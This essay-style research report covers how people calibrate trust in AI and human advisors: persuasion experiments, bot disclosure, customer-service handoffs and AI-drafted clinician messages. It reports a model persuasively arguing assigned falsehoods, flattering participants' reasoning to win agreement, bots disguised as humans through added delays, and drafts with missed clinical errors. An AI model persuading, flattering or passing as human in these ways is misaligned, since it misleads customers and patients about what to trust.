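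Giving the human advisors less credit for their record looks more like good judgement than prejudice in favour of machines. Human advisors who had been assigned the right answer still said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One supported a correct answer by explaining that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", and another claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears this and then learns that the answer was right may well think the advisor was lucky, which is true in a sense, because the researchers had chosen the answer. In Lee and See's terms, the human advisors had good performance and a visibly poor process.

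People also seemed better at spotting false claims from human advisors than from the model, though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. Human advisors persuaded 65% of people with true claims and 33% with false ones, a gap of 32 percentage points. The model's gap was 15 points and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). The two gaps did not differ significantly.

The advisor always disagreed, so participants ended up right by accepting a true claim or rejecting a false one. If half of the claims were true, these figures mean that about 66% of people with a human advisor finished with the correct answer, compared with about 58% of those with the model. The model was more persuasive but left people less accurate, because it was almost as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

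This result depends on the researchers' decision to have the model argue for falsehoods half the time. If it had answered freely, it would usually have been right, and its persuasiveness would then have helped. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. A customer who can't tell who is answering therefore has more to gain from a good model than from a good human adviser, and more to lose if the model is wrong or the company has told it to steer customers away from refunds.

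Human advisors may have struggled to persuade people of false claims partly because they are poor liars. On the last question, only 26% of people believed a human advisor who had originally given the right answer but then had to argue for a falsehood, compared with 43% when the advisor had originally believed the falsehood. This comparison rests on small numbers, but it suggests that the advisor's discomfort or lack of conviction helped protect people, and a language model instructed to persuade may not show either.

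### What the arguments gave away

In all four experiments, people resisted falsehoods better when they were more confident beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the model's claim was unrelated to its record. The model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood, by about one percentage point among people who began with 50% confidence in their own answer and about 17 points among those who began with 90%. Almost all of this difference came from people who were right to begin with, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were.

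People mostly ask for advice when they are not confident. A customer asking about a shop's laptop returns policy has no firm idea what it is, so a fluent wrong answer should be about as convincing as a fluent right one.

Participants who reported more training in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, but they were not noticeably better at resisting the model's advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted it somewhat more, whether the advice was correct or not. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire measuring this trait resisted more by about four percentage points.

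Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics that went with success, using a language model to classify 3,563 conversations. When the AI advisor complimented the participant's reasoning, its odds of persuading them were about 80% higher, after allowing for other tactics and for signs of disagreement. The link also appeared when the researchers looked only at the advisor's opening message and took account of what the participant had just written, which makes it less likely that the advisor was simply praising people who were already coming round. Only an experiment that assigns flattery at random could settle whether it makes people easier to persuade. If it does, then flattery, like the supportive manner of Yan's chat agents, attracts trust without indicating whether an answer is right.

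### Guesses about who was advising

At the end of Experiment 4, participants judged whether their advisor had been a human or an AI. Of those advised by an AI, 94% said it was an AI, as did 53% of those advised by a human.

People could tell humans and models apart much better than in Yan's group chats, where they were barely above chance. On the same scale, d′ here is about 1.5. They also leaned heavily toward answering "AI". They rarely mistook the model for a person, but they mistook half of the human advisors for AI. If humans and models were equally common, an answer of "human" would be right about 89% of the time and an answer of "AI" only about 64% of the time.

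The length and speed of the model's messages probably revealed that it was an AI. Its messages had a median of 237 characters, against 56 for the humans', but arrived at nearly the same intervals, so the model wrote roughly 500 characters a minute and the humans about 100. A company that wanted to hide its bot could have it write short, imperfect messages, as Yan's agents did, so the 94% is a poor guide to how often customers would spot a bot.

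Whether people believed their advisor was a human or an AI made no significant difference to how often they were persuaded. Among people with a human advisor, those who thought it was an AI and those who thought it was a person accepted its answer on the last question at nearly the same rate (51% and 47%, p = 0.64). With around 60 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Among people with the model, 89% of those who took it for a human were persuaded, compared with 69% of those who did not, but only nine people made that mistake, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

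Liu and colleagues got very similar results from a larger group. They had told participants in advance that their partner might be a human or an AI. About 91% recognised Claude as an AI, while 51% of those with a human partner thought their partner was an AI. The 161 people who made this mistake and the 157 who didn't were equally easy to persuade and equally accurate.

These findings appear to conflict with the label experiments, in which the word "human" raised trust and, in Nahar and colleagues' work, made bad arguments look better. The timing of the belief may explain the difference. A label comes before the text and can change how people read it. Jones and Liu asked about identity after the last conversation, and some participants may not have thought about it until then. The conversation may also have influenced their guesses. Someone impressed by an advisor might conclude that it was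 an AI, which would hide any tendency to trust AIs less.

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment also had less reason to care whether their advisor was a person or an AI, because they had seen the correct answers to four questions. Identity is a useful clue to reliability when people have nothing better, but it should change their confidence very little once they know how often a particular advisor has been right. Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether beliefs about identity matter more when people have no record of the advisor's accuracy.

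### Truthful labels that people doubted

If half of all unidentified humans are mistaken for machines, telling people that they are talking to a person may not fully correct the mistake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), many of the people who were told this didn't believe it.

The experiment had 572 participants. Those making a decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize, if they won, would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers truthfully told everyone who their partner was and stressed that the study involved no deception.

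Everyone who had talked to the language model believed that it was a language model, but only 64% of those who had talked to a person believed that they had (95% confidence interval 56% to 72%). The human advisors also had doubts, and only 60% of them believed that the person asking for advice was human.

Labeling the advisor as human may have convinced some people. In this experiment, 36% thought they were dealing with an AI, compared with about half of the people with unidentified human advisors in the other two experiments. But the experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, and 36% is a large share to disbelieve a true statement. Some participants may have known that psychologists often deceive people. Customers have a different reason for doubt, because a company that wants to pass off a bot as an employee can easily make the same statement.

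Such doubt limits how much disclosure can improve calibration. In the shop where employees are right 70% of the time and the bot 90%, a customer told that an employee is answering should be 70% confident in the reply. If 36% of customers assume it is really the bot, average confidence will be about 77%, which is too high even though the shop told the truth. Where employees are more reliable than the bot, the same disbelief would make customers trust them too little. Disbelief also weakens the measured effect of a "human" label in any experiment that averages believers and doubters together.

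Wrongly labeling someone as an AI can also change how other people treat them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide points worth money in groups of three. All the players were human and played under the same rules, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In groups with both human and AI labels, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round, and there was little sign that the gap narrowed over ten rounds. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a human.

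The participants were bargaining rather than taking advice, and offering someone fewer points doesn't necessarily mean distrusting them. Still, the result shows that a label people see in advance can affect their behaviour, which Jones and Liu could not show because they collected guesses afterwards. Customers may therefore treat an employee they mistake for a bot worse than one they recognise as a person.

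Knowing that an advisor was an AI did not obviously lower participants' opinion of it in Maier and colleagues' experiment. They rated the language model as more trustworthy than the human advisors (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations), and also as more rational and more convincing. These gaps remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had doubted that their human advisor was human, so such doubts do not explain them.

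Effort probably explains much of the difference in trust. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisors, and was much more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. It was also more agreeable, endorsing what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. People rated the advisor's honesty, competence and loyalty, and an advisor who approves of their plans may score well on all three. Because the label and the quality of the conversation varied together, the experiment can't show how much people would have trusted the same words under a human name.

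Despite the higher ratings, donations did not differ significantly. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. When advisors named an amount, the model and the humans suggested almost the same one, about £36. Because the advice was so similar, and so often supported what the person already intended, even complete trust in the model would have changed few decisions. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, so the donations can't show which advisor deserved more trust.

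## Handoffs between chatbots and employees

In those experiments, each participant dealt with one advisor throughout. In customer service, an employee may take over from a chatbot partway through a chat, and the chatbot may later resume. Each transfer is a handoff, and the customer may not be able to tell that it has happened.

### Employees behind a bot called Lisa

A hybrid service agent is a chatbot and human employees who answer through one interface. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) studied one on the website of a multinational telecommunications company, where it introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". Software classified each message by what the customer wanted, such as to cancel a contract, and gave the classification a confidence score. If the score was above 0.95, Lisa sent a standard reply for that kind of request. Otherwise the message went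 to an employee, who could approve the software's suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats, but usually only briefly. The average chat contained about six messages from the chatbot and one from an employee.

The 0.95 threshold applied to the software's confidence that it had identified what the customer wanted, not to the accuracy of Lisa's replies. A standard reply can be out of date, or miss something unusual about the customer's contract, even when the software has identified the request correctly.

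This division of work can also make employees look less reliable than they are. Suppose a bot answers 95% of routine questions and 50% of unusual ones correctly, while employees manage 97% and 80%. If the bot keeps the routine questions and passes on the rest, its replies will be right 95% of the time and the employees' replies 80% of the time, even though employees are better at both kinds. A customer who sees a handoff should therefore be less confident in the next answer than in the bot's routine ones. The handoff still raises the chance of a correct answer to that question from 50% to 80%.

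Before the experiment, the company had not told customers about the employees. For two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the service. In one, Lisa's greeting said that a human colleague would answer if Lisa couldn't. In another, Lisa said at the handoff that it didn't know the answer and that a human colleague would reply shortly. The third version had both notices and the fourth had neither. Customers who got no handoff notice read only that Lisa was looking for an answer while an employee handled their message.

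To check that people understood the notices, the researchers showed 120 other participants a video of a typical chat in one of the four versions. These viewers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed a human had been involved. The average was 1.46 without disclosure, 3.76 with the notice at the start, 6.17 with the notice at the handoff and 6.06 with both. Ratings varied most after the notice at the start, which is reasonable because those viewers had been told only that an employee might step in.

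The notices changed how real customers wrote and how much work employees had to do:

| Notice | Customers | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,179 | 7.1 | 0.74 | 38 seconds |
| At the start | 2,326 | 8.8 | 1.03 | 53 seconds |
| At the handoff | 2,110 | 7.2 | 1.02 | 54 seconds |
| Both | 2,351 | 8.9 | 1.26 | 63 seconds |

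Customers who read at the start that an employee might help wrote longer messages, closer to full sentences. Instead of typing "wrong bill", a customer might write a greeting, explain the problem and ask for help. The software of 2019 handled keywords better than full sentences, so it passed more of these messages to employees. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%.

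The change in style explains the effect of the opening notice better than the effect of the handoff notice. With the handoff notice alone, messages were hardly longer than with no notice, yet employees sent 38% more replies. The researchers' statistical model shows a small effect of the handoff notice on style (p = 0.010), but most of the extra replies probably had another cause. Customers may have had more to ask once they knew an employee had arrived.

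The group sizes are also odd. The two versions with a notice at the start had 4,677 customers and the two without had 4,289, a gap that equal random assignment would very rarely produce. Perhaps some people who would otherwise have closed the window stayed because the notice mentioned a human colleague. In that case the groups differed in more than what they had read, although the researchers found them similar in device and location.

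The researchers scored how fully each chat resolved the customer's problem and found no significant difference between the versions. They did not measure trust calibration, which would have required asking customers how likely they thought a reply was to be correct. Judging by the video ratings, though, customers who see no notice probably give the bot too much credit. Viewers who saw no notice were almost certain that no human had taken part, but in the real service an employee stepped into most chats. Customers who credit the bot with answers that needed an employee's help will expect too much of a bot that has no employees behind it.

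### Why customers wrote differently

Gnewuch and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why the notices changed people's style. The 288 participants believed they were testing a new customer service platform, and had to find out why an imaginary phone bill was so high. They saw the same four combinations of notices, but this time a chatbot ran every conversation from start to finish. It paused for 50 seconds at the supposed handoff, the average time employees had taken to reply in the real service.

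Participants who saw a notice worried more about the impression they were making. On a seven-point scale, this concern averaged 2.74 without a notice and between 3.51 and 3.66 with one or both. Those who worried more wrote more conversationally (p = 0.004), but their opinion of the agent's competence and warmth did not explain the change in style. Customers apparently wrote in full sentences because sending bare keywords to a person seems rude, so their longer messages aren't evidence that they expected better answers.

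But concern about impressions can't be the whole explanation. Participants who saw both notices were no more concerned than those who saw one, yet they wrote the longest messages, averaging 12.3 words. The average was 9.0 words for participants who saw only the notice at the start and 10.6 for those who saw only the notice at the handoff.

The more worrying result for calibration is that a false handoff notice and a 50-second pause convinced many participants that a person had stepped in. Participants who saw the notice rated human involvement at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 2.01 among those who saw no notice, although none of them had dealt with a human. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, found that many people doubted a truthful statement that their advisor was human.

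Most participants said they would want to know if employees were working behind a chatbot. They also expected to feel fooled, and to trust the company less, if they found out later that it had kept this from them. Customers therefore wanted disclosure, but disclosure made more work for the company's employees. That extra work has probably decreased since 2019, because current language models handle full sentences well, and Gnewuch and colleagues expected the effect on workload to fade as chatbots improved. Better software would not stop people from worrying about what an unseen employee thinks of them.

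### A fast employee after a failed bot

Lisa's customers could mistake an employee's work for a bot's because nobody mentioned the employees. Customers can make the same mistake even after a chatbot openly transfers them to an employee. Zhang and Narayandas (2025) studied 138 customer service employees and more than 250,000 chats over a year, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The employees gained access to an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. With the tool, they replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages also contained more empathy, information and solutions, as classified by a language model. New employees benefited most.

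Zhang and Narayandas's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* gives the underlying estimates. The company, which delivered prepared meals to subscribers, gave employees the tool on different dates, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access cut reply time by about 22% (a drop of 0.250 in its logarithm) and raised the sentiment of the customer's last message by 0.451 on a scale with a maximum of 2. Two other methods, designed to handle the staggered start, also showed a clear benefit, but its size varied, with reply time falling by 16% and 33% and sentiment rising by 0.28 and 0.42.

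Many customers reached these employees only after a chatbot had tried to help them. If the chatbot had failed and the employee then answered very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to the bot. In those chats, longer delays before the employee's replies improved customers' sentiment. Speed was already an unreliable cue in Yan's group chats, and AI suggestions make it even less reliable by letting employees reply almost as fast as software.

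The customers were partly right to suspect an AI. One may have written every word of the reply, but an employee decided to send it. The customers were wrong to treat the reply as another attempt by the bot that had just failed them, and this mistake could lead them to reject a good answer.

Suppose a bot that has already misunderstood a question has a 20% chance of getting it right on the next try, and an employee has an 85% chance. If a reply comes quickly and the customer thinks the bot and an employee are equally likely to have sent it, the customer should be 52.5% confident in it (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the same reply comes more slowly and the customer is now 90% sure that an employee sent it, confidence rises to 78.5%. When an employee did send it, the delay brings the customer's trust closer to the correct level of 85%.

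After a chatbot failure, employees also used a smaller share of the AI's suggestions, by about two percentage points. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether seeing one AI fail made employees doubt the other or whether employees expected the customer to be tired of machines. They counted a suggestion as used only if the employee sent it word for word, so the share would also have fallen if employees reworded more suggestions to sound more human.

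Sentiment is an imperfect measure of trust, because a friendly reply can please a customer and still be wrong. Sentiment may not even reflect whether the problem was solved. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that it barely improved when customers complained repeatedly about a problem employees could not fix, such as wrong deliveries. The estimates in the appendix are less clear. Sentiment rose by about 0.26 for repeated complaints and 0.41 for requests to cancel, and the result for repeated complaints was not significantly different from the result for the mixed group of other enquiries.

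### Delay or disclosure

Zhang and Narayandas discuss two options for a company whose customers mistake its employees for a bot. The company could delay the AI's suggestions to slow the employees down, or it could explain after a chatbot failure that a person is now in charge and that the AI only offers suggestions.

Delay is a sign of a human only while bots reply faster than people, and a company can add the same delay to its bot. In the example above, a customer who mistook the bot's slow reply for a person's would then have 78.5% confidence in an answer with a 20% chance of being right. The more often companies delay replies to make them seem human, the less customers can infer from a reply's speed about who wrote it.

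Delay can also raise people's opinion of an answer without changing their belief about who wrote it. Washington Square News (2026) reports an experiment at New York University in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov had 240 people evaluate chatbots that replied at different speeds. Participants rated the slower replies as more useful and intelligent, even though the content was identical. Sentiment at the meal company may therefore have improved partly because people assume slow answers are thoughtful, which would raise trust regardless of the answers' quality.

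Disclosure avoids the wait and can include details that a pause can't convey, such as the employee's name and the AI's part in the reply. A name alone may not be enough. One employee at the meal company introduced herself with "This is Coral and I'm here to help you", which a chatbot could send just as easily. A false notice can fool people too, as Gnewuch and colleagues' second experiment showed, but unlike a pause, it contains a claim that a customer or regulator can later check against the company's records.

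Customers told only that a human is answering may believe that the employee wrote every word. Mentioning the AI's suggestions would correct that and may reduce trust only slightly, since Nahar and colleagues found that people treated comments labelled "human with AI assistance" much like human ones. But that label also made people overlook bad arguments. Zhang and Narayandas did not test such a notice, so it is unclear whether it would lead customers to check important answers or only reassure them.

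### Gatekeeper aversion

Customers who ask for a person as soon as a chatbot appears may dislike the process rather than distrust AI. In operations research, a gatekeeper is a first point of contact that handles some requests and passes the rest to an expert, like a receptionist in a clinic. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) call reluctance to use such a service "gatekeeper aversion" and describe experiments designed to separate it from a dislike of AI.

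Participants chose between two ways of getting an imaginary request resolved. They could wait in line for a live agent, who always succeeded, or start at once with a chatbot that might fail. After a failure, they had to wait in line for a live agent anyway. If p is the chatbot's chance of success, then

expected time with the chatbot = chatbot time + (1 − p) × (waiting time + agent time)

Suppose each stage takes 20 seconds, so the live agent takes 40 seconds including the wait. A chatbot that succeeds half the time also takes 40 seconds on average (20 + 0.5 × 40). If it succeeds 75% of the time, the average falls to 30 seconds, and a person who only wants to save time should choose the chatbot.

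Each participant made 33 such choices, in three sets of 11, and then had to sit through three of them, chosen at random, before collecting a fixed payment. A poor choice could therefore waste their time. The researchers told participants how long each stage would take and how likely the first stage was to succeed. They used three versions of the task to find out what put people off. The analysis covered 597 participants.

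In the simplest version, nothing on the screen mentioned a chatbot or an agent, and the two-stage option always involved both stages, with the times adjusted to keep the expected total the same. People who cared only about total time would have chosen it in 5.5 of every 11 decisions. Participants chose it in 4.47 when the stages were short and 4.32 when they were twice as long. They accepted a longer total time to avoid being transferred, which Kagan and colleagues call transfer aversion. The second version also didn't mention a chatbot or an agent, but it restored the chance that the first stage would be enough. Participants chose the two-stage option even less often, because they also disliked not knowing how long the service would take.

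In the third version, the researchers labelled the two options "live agent" and "chatbot". The labels made participants somewhat less likely to choose the chatbot when the stages were long (p = 0.046), but made no significant difference when they were short. Most of the reluctance to choose the chatbot option was present even without the labels.

Two preliminary tests found no clear preference between a chatbot and a human agent. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds with a chatbot and 20 seconds with an apparent human agent, then chose one of them for a further 40 seconds; 56 chose the agent. In the other, 100 people chose between two-stage services that differed only in whether the first stage was a chatbot or a person, and 49 chose the person. Neither test is large enough to rule out a preference of several percentage points, and the human in both was simulated with prompts on a screen.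 When research assistants later played the live agent in a chat, participants chose the chatbot about seven percentage points less often than when the agent was simulated.

These choices again show that reliance can differ from trust. Participants knew the chatbot's success rate, so they had no reason to underestimate it when they avoided the chatbot. A customer of a real service may also think the bot would probably solve the problem, but ask for an employee to avoid a possible transfer. This could help explain why customers in Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment asked for an employee more often after a notice at the start. Once they knew about the employees, they may have seen Lisa as an obstacle to reaching them. Still, 96.7% of all chats contained no such request.

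Customers can also have good reason to avoid real chatbots. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about recent customer service contacts. Of those who had used a chatbot, 34% to 42% said it had resolved their request, compared with 79% to 87% of those who had dealt with a live agent. These figures rely on memory, and the two groups may have brought different problems. The figures may also be out of date for services that have since moved to better models.

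A chatbot that admits its limits may put people off less than one that hides them. One study compared a chatbot that truthfully reported when it couldn't resolve a request with one that always offered a solution, which might be wrong. When stages were short, people chose the honest chatbot more often (p = 0.019). When stages were long, honesty made no significant difference, but showing people the average total time for each option clearly increased their use of the chatbot. Customers who know when a chatbot can't resolve a request can also rely on its other answers with more confidence.

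Participants always found out whether the chatbot had resolved their request, so the experiments left out one of the main risks of a real handoff. The laptop customer, for example, could accept a wrong answer and leave without reaching an employee. The experiments also did not test a hidden handoff like Lisa's. Hiding a transfer might spare customers some of the annoyance that Kagan and colleagues measured, but it would also remove the information they need to judge each reply.

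### What a handoff notice should contain

Suppose a shop's bot tells the laptop customer that returns are possible within 60 days, and the customer asks whether this also applies to an opened box. The bot can't answer with confidence, so it passes the question to an employee. A notice that a human colleague will reply, like the one in Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment, corrects the customer's belief about who will write the next answer, provided the employee really writes it. The customer still doesn't know who wrote the earlier reply about the 60 days or whether anyone has checked it.

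The notice should first identify who is answering now, including any part an AI plays. At the telecommunications company, employees could confirm the software's suggestion, edit it or write their own reply, but customers saw the same handoff notice in all three cases. Employees also had the same standard replies as the chatbot, so customers could hardly tell from the wording who had written a reply. "An employee wrote this reply" and "an employee approved this reply from our chatbot" would give them a better idea of what they were reading. It would also help customers to know why the handoff happened, since a question the chatbot couldn't answer is probably harder than average and the employee may find it hard too.

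Customers also need to know who wrote the earlier replies. Otherwise, a customer transferred to an employee may assume that the employee wrote those replies too, and trust the bot's answers too much. If the bot failed, the customer may instead distrust the employee because of the bot's mistakes. Labels on individual messages would prevent both errors. A single notice at the top of the chat is easier to miss. Three quarters of the people who chatted with "Sara, a chatbot" missed that description.

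The third thing to include is what the employee has checked. Suppose the bot's answer about the 60 days has an 80% chance of being right. An employee who checks it against the returns policy would catch three quarters of wrong answers and never reject a right one. If the employee lets the answer stand after checking it, the probability that it is right becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

If the employee has not looked at the answer, the probability stays at 0.80. A customer who takes an employee's arrival as approval of the whole conversation will therefore be 14 percentage points too confident in the earlier answer. Customers can make the same mistake when employees supervise an AI agent, as they did in an experiment on the shopping site Taobao, because a supervisor may not have checked every reply.

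For the laptop customer, a useful notice might read: "Maria, an employee, is answering now. Our chatbot wrote the earlier replies. Maria has checked the 60-day limit but not the refund amount." The customer can then rely on the time limit and ask again about the refund amount. If Maria has checked nothing, the notice should include that. None of the experiments tested a notice this detailed, so we don't know how many customers would read it and adjust their trust.

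The right time for a notice depends on what customers need it for. To judge a particular reply, they need to know its source when it arrives. Neither of Lisa's notices covered replies sent after the chatbot resumed. Employees who stepped in sent fewer than two messages per chat on average, so a customer who saw the handoff notice could easily have mistaken some of the chatbot's later messages for a person's.

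Whether or not the law gives customers a right to reach a person, it makes sense to mention the employees before customers type anything and to identify the author of each reply as it appears. People may tell a machine things they would not tell a person, so a notice at the handoff comes too late if an employee is about to read what they have already written. Earlier research that Gnewuch and colleagues summarise also found that customers became more aggressive when they learned only after a chatbot failed that they could speak to an employee.

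## Clinicians' messages drafted by AI

Many doctors and nurses now answer patients by approving replies that software has drafted, which they can send unchanged, much as employees at the telecommunications company could. The patient sees only the name of a clinician, whom they may have known for years, and will probably assume that the clinician has at least checked the message. In a test with deliberately flawed drafts, most doctors missed most of the errors.

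### How a draft becomes a signed reply

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients can see test results and write to their clinic. Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. A language model drafts a reply using the message and information from the patient's health record. The clinician can send the draft as is, edit it, or write a new reply. In each case the patient gets a message from the clinician.

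Clinics adopted these tools because patients were sending them more messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. When Medical Economics published *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems were already using AI to help with these messages, many through Epic, a widely used health records system.

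Patients who know that their clinic has an AI drafting tool still can't tell whether it wrote a particular reply, because clinicians differ so much in how they use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft typically kept about 86% of it.

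The wording is not much help either in telling whether a doctor or an AI wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5. They recognised 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors'. Patients have less experience of how doctors write, and a draft that a doctor has partly rewritten should be even harder to recognise.

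### What patients think of the drafts

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. The 1,455 participants each received up to three imaginary exchanges between a patient and a clinic, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. Separately, the researchers told participants that the author was human, that it was an AI, or nothing about the author, so some labels were false.

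Participants preferred the AI's replies regardless of how they were labeled. On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored higher than the doctors' by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for people felt. The AI's replies satisfied 85.0% of readers, compared with 75.6% for the doctors'. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which probably explains some of the difference.

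The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The human label and no label produced similar ratings. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, though they did not ask participants what they had assumed.

The label had less effect than the text. The researchers found no interaction between the two, so their effects can be added. A truthfully labeled AI reply should score about 0.17 points higher than a truthfully labeled doctor's reply (0.30 − 0.13). A clinic that discloses its use of AI would therefore lose some, but not all, of the gain in satisfaction. The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the label's effect, unlike in the chats with Leon, where disclosure lowered trust only when the stakes were high.

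Cavalier and colleagues also conclude that patients do not show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other advice is more accurate. Their survey can't establish this because it measured satisfaction rather than reliance, and a patient could be just as satisfied with a warm, detailed reply that overlooked a blood clot. Doctors had also checked the AI's replies for accuracy beforehand, so participants had no wrong advice to accept or reject.

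### Errors that doctors signed

Whether patients get such a reply depends on the clinician who reviews the draft. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area, in a simulation described in Medical Economics. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages and could edit them before "sending". Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

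For each of the four faulty AI drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed the error. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the sick child. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Only one doctor caught and corrected all four errors. This sounds worse than it is, because even a doctor with an 80% chance of catching each error would miss at least one of the four 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The miss rate for each error, which was still high, is a better measure.

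The figures also show that doctors can edit a draft and still miss an error in it. If at least 13 doctors missed an error and no more than nine sent the draft unchanged, at least four changed something else and left the error in. Doctors often edit for other reasons. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. When the doctors told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they saved effort, but new errors appeared.

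Some errors are hard to catch because the draft contains nothing false. Every sentence in a reply about stomach viruses may be accurate, but the doctor has to notice that the reply should have been about something else. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts with clinicians' replies and found that models were particularly poor at drafting questions to get more information from patients. For the patient with the swollen calf, the most important part of the reply may be a question about breathlessness that is missing from the draft.

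It is less clear how much the AI drafts contributed to this. According to Medical Economics, every doctor in the simulation worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies. The patients were also fictitious, and a doctor who knows a child has a family history of diabetes might read the message differently.

An experiment on radiologists gives stronger evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures do not include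 the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. After the first ten images, nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, probably more than in a system a hospital would buy.

### What a signature vouches for

A clinician whose name is on a message accepts responsibility for it. This gives the patient a reason to trust the message, whether the clinician or an AI wrote it, while an unsigned chatbot reply gives no such reason. The name also suggests that the clinician has checked the advice, and patients can easily put too much trust in that.

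Suppose a share e of drafts contain an error, doctors miss a share m of those errors, and they correct the rest without adding new ones. Then

reliability of signed replies = 1 − e·m

If 5% of drafts are wrong and doctors miss 65% of the errors, about one signed reply in 31 will be wrong, compared with one in 20 if doctors didn't check the drafts. A patient who assumes that doctors catch nine errors in ten will expect one wrong reply in 200.

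Better drafts would make the signed replies more reliable but the signature less informative. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If a newer model is wrong only 1% of the time, and doctors miss 90% of its errors because they rarely see any, the replies will be right 99.1% of the time. That is an improvement, but the doctors' review adds only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.75 before. A patient who trusts such a message because a doctor signed it would be trusting a reliable message, but nearly all of its reliability would come from the AI's draft.

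AI drafts are probably improving. In October 2026, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from two systems built on newer models averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing. But the clinicians were rating general quality and looking for faults, and the study did not establish that the drafts were clinically safe.

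### Drafts in working clinics

The simulation's miss rate may not apply to real clinics, where mistakes have consequences and doctors know their patients but have less time. Most research on live use has measured how often clinicians use the drafts and how long they take to reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafting from 2023 to 2025. Most used simulated messages or old ones with the patients' identities removed. In the live trials, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and they edited nearly all the ones they used.

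*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a much larger live study from 2026, which analysed 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. This study did not measure accuracy either. After Epic's drafting tool arrived in December 2024, adoption was associated with an 8.6% increase in the time patients waited for a reply, but when clinicians used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter. They may have saved time on typing or on checking, or chosen drafts mainly for easy questions, but we can't tell which from the waiting times.

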